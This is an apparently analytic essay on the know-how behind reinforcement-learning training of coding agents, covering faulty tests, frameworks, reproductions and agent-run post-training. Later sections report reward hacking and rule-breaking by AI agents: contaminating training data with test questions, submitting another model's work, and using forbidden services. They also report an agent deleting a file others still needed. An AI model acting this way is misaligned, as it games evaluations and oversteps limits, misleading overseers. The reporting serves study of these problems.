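The reward curve can't show how much harm the faulty tests do, because it comes from those same tests. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on different sets of 512 tasks and tested the resulting models on other projects. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three runs.

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
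|---|---|---|
| None (the untrained model) | 57.2 | 53.8 |
| Original tasks | 60.2 | 53.5 |
| Original, without those the model never solves | 61.3 | 51.4 |
| Audited tasks | 62.6 | 56.2 |
| Audited tasks with extra tests | 62.6 | 57.3 |

Auditing the tasks added 2.4 points on one benchmark and 2.7 on the other. These gains are modest and come from few runs, but averaged over the two benchmarks, every run on audited tasks improved more than any run on the original tasks.

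Dropping the tasks that a model never solves is a common shortcut, but it achieved little, as the third row shows. Of the original tasks that the model never solved, 74% had a test that rejects correct repairs. However, when all eight attempts fail, the model learns nothing from the task under GRPO, so the bad test only wastes computing time. The harmful tasks are those that the model sometimes solves, where the reward separates correct repairs by an irrelevant detail. In one of them, the bug report called for a warning message without giving the text, and the tests accepted only the original programmer's wording, so training rewarded whichever attempts happened to guess it. Such tasks supplied about a fifth of the groups from which the model learned, with or without the shortcut.

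The extra tests in the last row caught about a quarter of the wrong repairs but made no detectable difference to the scores. Other evidence is mixed. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which graders that pass wrong answers stalled training or made it collapse. Rajan cites a comparison on short programming exercises in which leaky tests changed the final score by only 0.2 points. One possible explanation is that many wrong repairs are mostly right, so rewarding them still teaches something useful. The worked example therefore measures misplaced reward, which may be much larger than the resulting loss of skill.

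A developer who looks only at coding benchmark scores would also miss the effect that matters most for safety. According to Faisal, Anthropic researchers found that models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously in other ways.

### Repairing a reward

When a model finds a loophole, somebody has to close it without creating another. Zhang and colleagues usually did this by adding the missing requirement to the bug report. In one case, one added sentence raised the model's successes from zero to seven out of eight attempts. But only 184 of their 588 attempted repairs passed a second audit, and they removed the other tasks.

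Adding tests is no easier. Rajan had a model write tests to block known cheats, and 61.9% of those that gave a clear result failed on the reference fix, so they would have rejected correct work. Another model then judged whether each test blocked its cheat. Where running the code could settle the question, only about half of the judge's positive verdicts were right. Rajan's rule is to run every new test on both the reference fix and the cheat, and never to rely on a model's verdict when running the code can check it.

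Two faults in Rajan's own software went unnoticed for a while despite this care. One program looked up cheats by their position in a file that a later run had overwritten, so 19 of the 20 cheats it wrote tests against were the wrong ones. Another applied the pieces of a patch that fitted and dropped the rest. Neither produced an error message. The faults resemble the scrambled weights that the LoongSage team found, and the published remedy, making the program stop whenever a patch doesn't apply in full, is just as easy to copy.

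Developers now build such checks into their pipelines. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that checks whether a task's tests enforce the requested behaviour, and a further check that the tests accept equivalent correct solutions. The team rewrote task descriptions where possible and excluded tasks it could not fix.

### Cheating rates in finished models

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, looks like a way to find out which companies are good at this work. It measures how often an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among 20 models, the rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, described by Faisal, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

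These cheating rates don't measure a company's know-how. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1%, and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%. Rates can differ more between one company's models than between companies, and the differences within a company could come from model size, the mix of training tasks, or later training that discourages cheating. The estimates are also quite uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5.

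At most, the comparison shows that a company can release one model that cheats often and another that rarely does. Outsiders can't tell whether its engineers learned something between the two releases or gave the problem more attention. The tracker also tests finished models on Gray Swan's tasks, so a low score doesn't show that the model's training environments were sound.

### Where the time and money go

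Machine time for building and checking environments is now cheap. Rajan's model calls for the SWE-smith audit cost $45.88, or about five cents per attempt. Engineers' time is the larger expense. SWE-bench Pro's maintainers repaired or retired 480 of 731 tasks for a second version, which took 404 engineer-hours, or about 50 minutes for each task changed. When Rajan attacked a sample of 100 tasks from the new version with Claude Sonnet 5.5, 23 still accepted a wrong repair.

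Patel and AJ wrote in 2025 that reinforcement learning needs much larger engineering teams than the earlier stage of training on text does. They listed an environment's tasks besides grading, such as responding quickly, surviving crashes and stopping an agent from using up the machine's memory. They called reward design a "dark art". AI companies were hiring people with doctorates to write hard questions and rubrics, and firms such as Scale AI, Mercor and Handshake did good business recruiting them.

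Kyle Corbitt, who founded the training company OpenPipe and now works at the cloud provider CoreWeave, describes a cottage industry that sells environments to the leading AI companies. In *The RL Fine-Tuning Playbook*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he calls it a good business for now but explains why he has declined to invest in any of the firms. He is fairly relaxed about reward hacking in his own work, because on a narrow task the cheating is so obvious that engineers can spot it and change the rubric. A customer who wants one model to do one job well may therefore need much less of this know-how than a company that trains a general agent on hundreds of kinds of task.

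### Secret or tacit

An environment is a collection of files, so a buyer gets the working dependencies, time limits and corrected tests without learning how anyone arrived at them. Similarly, a British laboratory bought a TEA laser after failing to build one. The market for environments is evidence that the know-how involved is not tacit in a deep sense, because sellers would otherwise have to send people along with the files.

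Much of the knowledge that followers lack is secret rather than tacit. Collins classifies secrets as relational tacit knowledge, but the owner of a secret could explain it and chooses not to. A secret can therefore get out through a single email, a departing employee or a competitor who publishes the same thing.

Patel and AJ give two examples of secrecy. The Qwen team published the number of questions it used in one stage of training, which was small, but not the number in the next stage, which was far larger. OpenAI's internal version of proximal policy optimisation differs materially from the one it published. Neither the missing number nor the differences between the two versions would be hard to put into words.

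| Know-how | Could its owner write it down? | Why followers may lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Working software versions for an old project | Yes, in a file | Nobody has built that project yet |
| Rules for resets, networks and timeouts | Yes, in a page or two | They haven't looked, or learned too late |
| Known exploits and the tests that block them | Yes, as a list and code | Companies keep most of theirs private |
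| Size of penalties and mix of tasks | Yes, as numbers | Commercial secrecy, and the numbers suit one model |
| Where to look when a run goes wrong | Partly | It comes from reading many transcripts |
| Whether a repair is good enough | Only case by case | It depends on standards that programmers share |

The last row is the closest to Collins's collective knowledge. Zhang and colleagues had to settle 374 disputed or uncertain tasks by having the two models examine each other's repairs and argue, and only one model supported 128 of the final verdicts. Two people reviewed 15 repairs labelled wrong, and one agreed with the label in 10 cases and the other in 12. No rule would have resolved all of these, because the question is what a reasonable programmer would have understood from the bug report.

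Yet the two models agreed on most tasks without discussion, and a single model's rating, made without running any code, matched the final verdict on at least 91% of tasks. The models had presumably learned the programmers' standards from the large amount of code and discussion in their training data. A follower who can use such a model also gets much of this shared judgement.

Developers keep some things secret for reasons other than commercial advantage. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they stay out of training data, and developers have the same reason to hide the tests that grade their agents. A published list of exploits helps every follower, but a published test suite can end up in the next model's training data and stop being a useful measure. Even a developer who wanted to share everything would have to keep some of its graders private.

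## What open frameworks carry and what they leave out

Developers who keep their graders private often publish the software around them. A framework such as verl or LoongSage contains a program that generates the model's outputs, a program that trains the model on them, code that copies the new weights from the training program to the generating program, and a library of algorithms. It also includes configuration files that list the model, tasks and settings for particular runs. To repeat a run, a user installs the software and starts it with one of these files.

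Working code can contain know-how that its users couldn't explain. The maintainers of verl, which has contributors from ByteDance and dozens of other companies and universities, warn against the 0.7 versions of vLLM, the program that generates the model's outputs, because bugs in those versions can exhaust the memory. Somebody presumably lost training runs to those bugs. A user who installs a newer version benefits from that experience without hearing about it, much as a laboratory that buys a DNA-copying machine doesn't need a technician who is unusually skilled at copying DNA by hand.

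The benefit is certain only while the user's set-up matches the one the engineers tested. Each verl recipe therefore comes with a file naming the version of verl it needs, in some cases the exact commit.

### Choices the user never sees

Frameworks also include design choices that most users don't know about. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Microsoft and three universities, compares how frameworks train an agent inside its harness, the program that will also run it after release. The harness exchanges text with the model, and converting that text back into tokens can produce different tokens from the ones the model generated. In one example, the model wrote "having" as "h" and "aving", but when the harness sent the conversation back for the next turn, the software split the word into "hav" and "ing".

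The agent extension of verl and the framework AReaL put the original tokens back, which keeps the conversation in one sequence. But the model wrote its next reply after reading the tokens "hav" and "ing", so training scores that reply as if it followed a token sequence the model never saw. Agent Lightning, Microsoft's framework, starts a new sequence where the tokens differ, which is accurate but repeats some computation.

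A harness also breaks up a rollout when it summarises the history or hands part of the job to a second agent. In the Microsoft team's coding run, only 36% of rollouts stayed whole, and the average rollout became 2.4 pieces. The framework must then average GRPO's rewards over either rollouts or pieces. Suppose an agent makes two attempts at the leap-day bug. The one that passes (reward 1) ends up in three pieces, and the one that fails (reward 0) stays whole. The average reward is 0.5 over rollouts and 0.75 over pieces. Averaging over pieces therefore shrinks the passing attempt's lead over the average from 0.5 to 0.25 and increases the failing attempt's deficit from 0.5 to 0.75.

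The same choice arises when the framework averages the training signal. He and colleagues give an example with three rollouts. Rollout A has pieces of 50 and 100 tokens, B has three pieces of 30, and C has one piece of 40. If every token's signal is equally large, the rollouts have the following shares of the update.

| Average taken over | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 54% | 32% | 14% |
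| Pieces | 33% | 50% | 17% |
| Rollouts | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Averaging over pieces gives B half of the influence only because the harness cut it into three.

He and colleagues think both calculations should count rollouts, and they tested this on a coding agent. Their baseline, which counted pieces for the average reward and averaged the signal over all tokens, solved 35.0% of the validation tasks. Correcting only the average reward lowered the score to 33.1%, and correcting both calculations raised it to 38.2%. An engineer who had tried only the first correction would probably have abandoned it. With about 400 validation tasks, chance alone could move each score by two or three points, so the order of the three is uncertain.

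The frameworks also differ in how much freedom they give the user and in whether they continue generating rollouts during training so that processors don't sit idle.

| Framework | Generating and training programs | Do generation and training overlap? | GRPO's average reward counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| verl | A choice of several | Optional | Rollouts (in the agent extension) |
| slime | SGLang and Megatron only | Yes | Pieces |
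| AReaL | SGLang or vLLM with Megatron or FSDP | Yes, and updates can interrupt a rollout | Pieces |
| Agent Lightning | vLLM with a trainer based on verl | No, they take turns on the same processors | Rollouts |

Users can fit verl to their own machines, but they have more combinations to check. slime supports one pair of programs, so its developers can find and fix more of the faults in that pair. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), AReaL compensates for old rollouts with a version of PPO that takes their age into account. Agent Lightning's code is only about 3,500 lines long. *MOLT* (2026) likewise keeps its training code short enough for a researcher or a coding agent to read in full, so the know-how in it is at least open to inspection.

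### The faults behind one LoongSage run

Baidu's LoongSage, released in October 2026, is the best-documented example of know-how stored as software. It has about 16,000 lines of Python, not counting tests, comments and blank lines. It relies on exact versions of SGLang and Megatron. The team fixes bugs in these programs with separate patches instead of maintaining its own modified copies, and can drop each patch once the program's own developers have fixed the bug.

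An appendix to *LoongSage* lists what went wrong while the team was stabilising one software-engineering run with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Many of the faults stopped the run:

- An early version of Megatron produced invalid numbers when the engineers turned on an option that overlaps parts of the calculation.
- The generating program ran out of memory while it was receiving new weights.
- A cache began to leak after several hundred steps. At that run's pace of more than an hour per step, this would take at least two weeks to appear.
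- The team stored the model's last layer with more digits to reduce the training-inference mismatch, and this broke the program that saves checkpoints.

Engineers can't always add fixes one at a time. In the last fault, a fix for a numerical problem caused a failure in an unrelated part of the software.

Other faults gave no error message. Besides the scrambled weights, a timing error in one kernel slightly changed how the model normalised its internal values, and a wrongly coded limit elsewhere in the model widened the mismatch. Nathan Lambert, who wrote the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says in *Lecture 4* of his course that the hardest bugs are silent implementation mistakes like these, not mathematical errors. The LoongSage team recommends measuring the gap between the two programs throughout a run, not only during setup.

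The team says its configuration files contain the fixes for these faults. Someone who uses one with the same software versions should avoid most of the faults without knowing about them. The files help less if the user changes the model or upgrades SGLang, because the settings don't show which faults they prevent. A user might reasonably remove the extra digits in the last layer to save memory, and the mismatch would grow without warning. The appendix reduces this danger by naming the faults, but it is only a few paragraphs long and doesn't explain how the engineers found them.

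### What one run can show

The LoongSage team reports four complete training runs, all on H20 processors, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Each server has eight of them.

| Task | Model | Servers | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 8 | Rose, then held at 0.75 to 0.80 |
| Maths | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6 | Rose from 0.45 to nearly 0.80 |
| Coding with the outside harness OpenCode | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 4 | Rose from 0.35 to 0.50 |
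| Learning from two teacher models | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | Rose quickly, then fell slightly |

These results show that the software can complete long runs with large models, including one with a harness whose inner workings it doesn't control. They show less about how good the resulting agents are, because the rewards come from training tasks and the team reports no separate benchmark score. The team also did not repeat a run with one of its fixes removed, so the results don't show which fixes were necessary.

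Successful runs of the same recipe seem to get similar scores. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports that the scores of three nearly identical runs of a small agent on 24 processors differed by about 1.6 points on familiar benchmarks and 2.0 on unfamiliar ones. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), three GRPO runs of a coding agent averaged 33.3% on SWE-bench Verified, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points.

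A few successful runs are weak evidence that a training recipe won't collapse. If a recipe collapsed in one run out of five, a single run would still succeed 80% of the time, and three runs in a row would all succeed about half the time. Someone who copies the configuration exactly could therefore have a run collapse by chance and spend weeks looking for a mistake they hadn't made.

### How fast one fix spread

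At the top of their post, Liu and colleagues kept a dated log of who had adopted the ByteDance engineers' remedy for training-inference mismatch.

| Date | Event | Days since the post |
|---|---|---|
| 17 September 2025 | The engineers publish the post | 0 |
| 13 October | verl adds the corrections, including a mask for whole rollouts | 26 |
| 20 October | slime adds them | 33 |
| 12 November | verl adds a more general version with documentation | 56 |
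| 2 December | DeepSeek reports using the mask for its V3.2 model | 76 |

On 15 October, two days after verl first included it, the mask fixed a crash reported on verl's public issue tracker. So the know-how was already helping people who had not taken part in the original work.

This looks like the opposite of the TEA laser, which nobody Collins interviewed had built from written sources alone. But according to the log, Yingru Li, who co-wrote the post, made the additions to verl, so in that case someone who already had the skill did the work. Two engineers outside the original team added the method to slime a week later. The log doesn't show whether they spoke to the post's authors. The date given for DeepSeek is when it published its paper, and its engineers must have adopted the mask earlier.

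The fix could spread this fast because the programs already computed both probabilities and the correction needed only a few more lines of code.

### A method that needs a larger organisation

Multi-teacher on-policy distillation, a newer way of finishing a model, shows how a much larger change spreads. A developer first trains several specialist models, for example one for maths and one for coding. A general model, the student, then attempts tasks from all the subjects. At each token of an attempt, training pulls the student's probabilities towards those of the relevant specialist by reducing

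$$D_{KL}[\pi_{student}\,\|\,\pi_{teacher}]=\sum_{v}\pi_{student}(v)\log\frac{\pi_{student}(v)}{\pi_{teacher}(v)}$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ that the student could write next. The result is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a rollout a single reward at the end, whereas this method gives the student a target at every token.

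According to the 2026 Interconnects conversation *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, the method first appeared in January 2026 in Xiaomi's MiMo Flash v2, which used about six specialists. DeepSeek used more than ten for its V4 model in April, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra followed in June with more than ten and two rounds of distillation. Public software offered the method by October, when *LoongSage* listed verl and AReaL as supporting several teachers. LoongSage's own version keeps idle teachers in the server's ordinary memory, so a single server was enough to train a 30-billion-parameter student from two teachers that came from LoongSage's own recipes.

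A large company took about three months to adopt a published idea, and several public frameworks had it within nine months. DeepSeek had a head start because its V3.2 model already combined six specialists in a different way, so it had to replace only the last stage. Some developers have not adopted the method. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 combines its specialists by training on examples of their work, and the published description of Kimi K2.5, a leading Chinese model, doesn't mention the method.

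Lambert and Timbers explain the method's popularity partly by how companies organise work. Maths, coding and agent skills eventually compete when they are trained together, whereas separate teams can each improve one specialist at the same time. Lambert says that the complexity of Olmo 3, Ai2's open reasoning model, was already close to the limit of what the institute could organise, so the team added reasoning to its existing recipe instead of rebuilding DeepSeek's. Software that distils ten specialists into one model doesn't help a team much if it lacks the staff to train ten good specialists.

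### Rebuilding agents from released code

Reproducing machine-learning research without the code is difficult even for experts. One long-running effort, cited in *RECLAIM* (2026), succeeded with 162 of 255 papers. Released code should help a great deal, and its wide use suggests that it does. The verl page lists more than seventy projects that use the framework, including a small-scale reproduction of DeepSeek's reasoning model. But the list probably omits failed projects, since their developers have no reason to add them.

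Failures are easier to find in *Reproducing OSS Agentic-RL Recipes*, a public log that records the model, hardware, data and outcome of each attempt to repeat an open recipe. Most other evidence comes from teams that reran someone else's recipe to start their own research. The table compares the processor time for several coding agents.

| Agent or study | Model size (billions of parameters) | Processor-hours |
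|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 32 | 9,180 (H100) |
| SkyRL-Agent | 32 | 4,601 (H100) |
| *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* | 14 | about 9,200 to 12,300 (A100) |
| Kang and colleagues | 27 | 234 (B200) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 9 | 168 to 401 (AMD MI355X) |

DeepSWE was the public starting point. Together AI, a cloud company that helped release it in 2025, says it was trained on about 4,500 R2E-Gym tasks for six days on 64 processors. The DeepSWE team published the training recipe. The *SkyRL-Agent* team (2025) trained a comparable agent with its own open software. According to *SERA* (2026), that agent scored 39.4% on SWE-bench Verified, similar to DeepSWE, with about half the processor time. At $2 per processor-hour, training cost about $18,000 for DeepSWE and about $9,000 for SkyRL-Agent.

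*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a more direct reuse of the DeepSWE recipe. The team used the same framework and collection of tasks, but with a model less than half the size and older processors. Each run took six to eight days on 64 of these processors, so training still required a lot of compute even with the recipe. The main engineering difficulty was launching as many as 512 environments for each step and keeping them connected to the training machines.

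By October 2026, a team led from Stanford and Yonsei universities had run verl's official GRPO pipeline on a single server (Kang, Kang et al., 2026, *ThunderSync*). After 234 processor-hours of training, their agent solved 74% of SWE-bench Verified when allowed three attempts per task. Their own improvement to the software cut the training to 121 processor-hours. The result shows that a university group could get a strong coding agent without first solving the infrastructure problems. It doesn't show that the same training now needed forty times less computing, because the team started from a much stronger open-weight model.

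Changing hardware is not necessarily an obstacle either. Zhang and colleagues ran their audited-task experiments on AMD processors, although much of this software first appeared on Nvidia's. verl also supports AMD, but its maintainers have validated only vLLM there and are still working on SGLang, so anyone who wants to copy an SGLang recipe through verl on AMD machines would have to do some of that work.

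### Missing data and missing scores

He and colleagues found that frameworks rarely included a complete example for training a coding agent. They set out to provide one using a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model and SWE-smith, a public collection of 59,136 tasks. Of these, 18,033 had no problem description, and 1,265 lacked the version of the code that the agent was supposed to repair. Some tasks required thousands of tests. The team removed all of these tasks and ran the untrained model four times on each of the rest. They kept about 5,000 tasks that the model sometimes solved and 1,000 that it never solved.

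During training, the agent learned to look up the original code in the project's history or download it, so the team blocked the history and most network access. R2E-Gym had cut off its agents' internet access a year earlier, but the SWE-smith tasks and the training software did not include that precaution. With the repairs in place, the model rose from 41.8% to 56.4% on SWE-bench Verified. The team published its scripts, so the next group can skip this work, but if it uses a stronger model it will have to choose the tasks again.

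A team reproducing a result also needs to know how the original team measured it. Zhang and colleagues started from the same 9-billion-parameter model as the Microsoft team, but it scored 57.2% before they trained it, about 15 points higher than in the Microsoft team's test. The two teams used different harnesses, and Zhang and colleagues left out about a fifth of the benchmark's tasks. The gap is as large as the Microsoft team's gain from reinforcement learning. Someone who reproduced the training perfectly but tested the model in another harness could easily conclude that the recipe had failed, or that it worked far better than it does.

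Search agents, which answer questions by looking things up, show a similar problem. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) retested six published agents under the same conditions and averaged four runs. Five scored between 18.8% and 57.6% over several benchmarks, below the 61.4% of the study's own basic agent. The developers of a competing agent chose the conditions, which may have suited the older agents badly. Even so, a published score is evidently a poor guide to how well a downloaded agent will perform under other conditions.

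### Working with one or two processors

The record is less encouraging for people without a cluster. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) describes trying to train agents on one or a few processors. When a search agent collapsed at step 30, Verma had eight relevant papers open, but none helped because they used far larger models and clusters and left out the failures. A 14-billion-parameter model also collapsed on SWE-bench tasks. Five further versions made the training stable, but the model did not learn. Verma decided that the model was too small to repair whole projects and turned to distillation. But the team that reused the DeepSWE recipe trained a model of the same size on 64 processors, so Verma may also have had too little computing power.

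Verma's book passes on this experience. It catalogues failures and has an index that lists the first thing to check for each symptom, such as a reward that rises while test scores fall. The book covers much of what framework code leaves out, though it reflects one person's runs on small models.

Published recipes also give followers something to improve. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) estimates that training its research agent cost about $1,700, compared with more than $30,000 for DR Tulu, an earlier agent with an open recipe. Better rubrics allowed training to stop after 140 steps instead of 1,900. The two teams used different processors, so the cost comparison is rough, but followers who can see where a recipe wastes effort may spend less than the people who wrote it.

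### What followers have to supply themselves

Most frameworks leave the tasks and graders to the user. LoongSage lets users add their own components in ten places, including the agent, the reward and the sandbox. The examples use public tasks, so anyone who follows them inherits the tasks' faults. Leading companies keep the environments they build or buy private, and training software cannot replace them.

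Code also can't be written in advance to suit every user's machines. NVIDIA's *SWE RL Case Study* isolates its environments with Apptainer, a container program, because it was the only one that would run inside the container system on NVIDIA's cluster. On another cluster, Apptainer could be unnecessary or impossible to use. An experienced engineer might get the environments running in a day, but each new site can need its own solution.

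Skill at deciding what to try next is harder to copy, because a released recipe doesn't help much with choosing between better data, a new reward and a longer run. Lambert told Interconnects that companies ask him for advice on their recipes, but that he can't give useful advice without spending twenty hours a week on the details. He said that even a fully documented recipe is hard to modify. The newsletter's article on Tülu 3 attributes success largely to the decisions of technical leads, who have to choose among many small experiments.

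Reading the results takes similar judgement. In LoongSage's software-engineering run, the mismatch between the two programs rose by about two thirds while the reward improved. In the OpenCode run, one step took 5,600 seconds when most took less than 2,000. The team could treat both as harmless because it knew how the runs ended. Someone watching a live run doesn't know how it will end, and has to decide whether to stop and lose days of work or continue and perhaps lose more.

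Compute determines how quickly a follower can acquire this judgement. Each run in the study by Zhang and colleagues took 21 to 50 hours on one server, so a team with one server could complete 14 to 34 runs in a month. With eight servers and LoongSage's settings for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a team could complete only about 500 to 600 steps in a month, which is perhaps a single run.

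## AI agents that recover or supply the know-how

A follower doesn't have to acquire all of this judgement first-hand, because AI agents can now supply some of it. An agent fills a gap in a paper much as an engineer would, by reading the code of related projects, making a guess, running the experiment, reading the log and trying again. It does all of this on a computer, whereas the novices in the biology trial had to carry out their instructions by hand.

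### One job from start to finish

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) includes a record of a job in which Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, had ten hours and one H100 processor to teach Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, to write Python functions. Before training, Gemma solved none of 20 sample problems.

The agent searched the web for training data and wrote a script for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. It chose about 203,000 examples, but the run hit a time limit after nearly six hours, when it was 38% complete. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, doubled the batch size and started again, and this run finished. The testing program then could not load the trained model because a file was missing. The agent worked out that Gemma also handles images and therefore needs a settings file for them. It downloaded the file,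 and the model scored 28.7%. A last round with 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%. The job took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in agent charges.

The settings file is a typical piece of relational knowledge, which somebody could pass on in one sentence if they thought of it. The builders of the TEA laser would have had to telephone another laboratory for such a detail, but the agent got it from an error message. The other lesson used much more of the budget, because the agent committed over half of it to a run that could not finish. An engineer who had done this before would have timed a few steps first.

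### Rebuilding methods from papers

Li and colleagues, who catalogued what papers leave out, also built PaperRepro, a system to recover the missing details. Released in March 2026, PaperRepro tries to produce working code from a paper in four stages.

1. It collects the papers that the target cites and that have public code. Several copies of a language model rank them by relevance, and the system keeps the best.
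2. For each component of the new method, such as a loss function, it decides whether it can reuse earlier code, has to adapt it, or has to write new code. In two of the fields tested, more than 70% of the first draft came from earlier projects.
3. It runs the draft, reads the errors and logs, compares the score with the published one, edits the code and repeats.
4. It consults a list of rules. To make the list, it had rebuilt groups of similar papers and noted what kept coming up, retaining a rule only if it improved results on papers it had set aside.

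The test set contained 40 recent papers on recommender systems, time series and graph learning. Li and colleagues measured each result by its performance gap,

$$\text{gap}=\frac{|P-\hat P|}{\max(P,\hat P)}$$

where $P$ is the score of the official code and $\hat P$ the score of the rebuilt code. If the official program scores 0.80 and the rebuilt one 0.72, the gap is 10%. A program that doesn't run scores 0, so its gap is 100%.

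PaperRepro's average gap was 10.04%, compared with about 35% for the next best system. Across task types, the average ranged from 3.3% to 25.4%. In two of the three fields, the researchers also tested the system with one part removed at a time.

| Part removed | Gap, recommender systems (%) | Gap, time series (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8 | 9.9 |
| Comparing components with earlier code | 21.8 | 25.4 |
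| Rules from groups of similar papers | 36.9 | 38.7 |
| Selecting the relevant cited papers | 44.3 | 47.7 |
| Running the code and correcting it | 49.6 | 52.3 |

Running the code mattered most. Some of that effect may come simply from crashes, because a few programs that crash can raise the average gap a lot. If 44% of the programs had failed to run and the rest had been as good as the full system's, the average gap would also have been 50%.

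The 10% figure makes the system look slightly better than it is. PaperRepro has access to the published score and keeps editing until its result is close, so it could reach the right number with the wrong method. Human experts who read the code gave it 8.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.2 for the next best system, which suggests this didn't happen often. A bigger limitation is that none of the 40 papers is about training agents.

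### Whether Collins's categories survive

Li and colleagues borrow Collins's three names but give them new definitions. They define tacit knowledge as

$$\mathcal K=\{\phi\in\Phi:\ R_0\nvdash_A\phi\ \text{ and }\ R_3\vdash_A\phi\}$$

Here $\Phi$ is the set of decisions needed to rebuild the method, and $\vdash_A$ means that agent $A$ can work out a decision from the material on the left. $R_0$ is the paper alone. $R_3$ adds the code of related papers, the logs from running the program, and the code and logs of a whole family of similar projects. A decision is relational if the agent can work it out with the related code, somatic if the agent also needs the logs, and collective if the agent needs the code and logs of the whole family.

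This definition leaves out any know-how that the agent cannot recover even with all the material. PaperRepro's success therefore can't rule out unrecoverable know-how, which may account for some of the last 10%. The definition also depends on the agent, so the same paper is less tacit for a better agent. Benjamin Sims's transactional view of weapons knowledge similarly implies that how much is tacit depends on the human reader.

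The decisions that Li and colleagues call somatic need no trained body, so they are not somatic in Collins's sense. His category still holds, but almost nothing in this kind of work belongs to it. Collins would call most of what PaperRepro recovered relational. In 1974 he could not have expected a newcomer to recover so much of it without a relationship with the people who had it, by running the program cheaply and often.

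The "collective" rules are even further from Collins's meaning. The first ones were plain engineering advice, such as keeping all the data on the same device, and later ones covered training tricks and simpler designs. PaperRepro stored the rules as text, and when the researchers gave them to four other language models, the models' results improved by 9.4% to 13.2% on average. Knowledge that one program can write down and another can read and use isn't collective as Collins uses the word. The programmers' shared sense of an acceptable repair is still a better candidate for collective knowledge.

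### Ten hours and one processor

PostTrainBench, the source of the Gemma example, tests whether agents can do post-training, the stage that turns a model that only continues text into a useful assistant. Each agent gets one of four base models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and one of seven benchmarks in maths, coding, function calling, science, medical advice and creative writing. The agent has internet access but no starter code, data or settings. Rank and colleagues estimate that the processor costs up to $30 per task.

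The overall score is a weighted average over the 28 combinations. A benchmark gets more weight if ordinary post-training raises scores on it less, so a point on the hard maths test AIME counts about three times as much as a point on function calling. Even so, function calling accounts for more than a third of the gain by Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in the first version of the paper.

| What Rank and colleagues tested | Score (%) |
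|---|---|
| Base models, no training | 7.5 |
| Agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 9.9 |
| Agent using Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 17.1 |
| Base models shown a few worked examples, no training | 18.1 |
| Agent using Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 |
| The developers' own post-trained versions | 51.1 |

The best score in the ICML version of *PostTrainBench* is 27.9%. In July 2026 the team released version 1.1, which makes cheating harder. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists official results for version 1.1, including 33.8% for Claude Opus 4.8. The best score thus more than tripled in under a year, although the last two scores come from different versions and are not exactly comparable.

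Most of this improvement takes only fairly elementary skill. Rank and colleagues expected the climb from 7.5% to around 30% to be relatively easy, because a base model often gives the right answer in the wrong format, which simple fine-tuning corrects. Even without training, showing the model a few examples raises the score to 18.1%. The researchers thought approaching 50% would probably take reinforcement learning, distillation from a stronger model or something new.

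Agents have already beaten professional engineers on narrow targets. One raised Gemma's score on function calling to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own post-trained version. Google wanted a broadly capable model, so this isn't evidence that the agent is the better engineer, but it matters to a developer trying to catch up who wants only one ability.

More time helped less than one might expect. The agent with Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, and when Rank and colleagues allowed twenty hours, agents often stopped before ten. Skill at choosing the next experiment, which Interconnects credits for much of Ai2's success, seems to be scarce among agents too.

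### Cheating during training

An automated judge read each agent's code and gave any run that broke the rules the score of the untrained model. In the later rounds of testing, it flagged 23 violations by five agents. Opus 4.6, the best agent, received the most flags, with 12 in 84 runs.

Some violations were blatant. An agent using MiniMax M2.5 copied all 448 questions of the science benchmark into its training data ten times. After several failed attempts at training, Kimi K2.5 submitted the developer's finished model instead. Others were harder to spot. Opus 4.6 put test problems into its training data under slightly altered function names. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted early on that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's service, but did so about five hours later, probably because the rule was no longer in its context window.

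One pattern began with a missing piece of relational knowledge, namely that the part of the function-calling dataset labelled "train" contains the test questions. GPT-5.1 Codex Max often trained on it, and it would be hard to say from the outside whether this was dishonesty or ignorance. An experienced colleague would have warned a newcomer about the label.

### Agents and reinforcement learning

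Nearly all the agents relied on supervised fine-tuning. Only those using Claude models tried reinforcement learning, and they always used GRPO after a first stage of fine-tuning. Sonnet 4.6 used it on a third of its tasks and Opus 4.6 on 3%. The reward simply checked whether the final answer matched. PostTrainBench therefore shows little about whether agents can keep a long training run stable or design a reward that resists exploitation.

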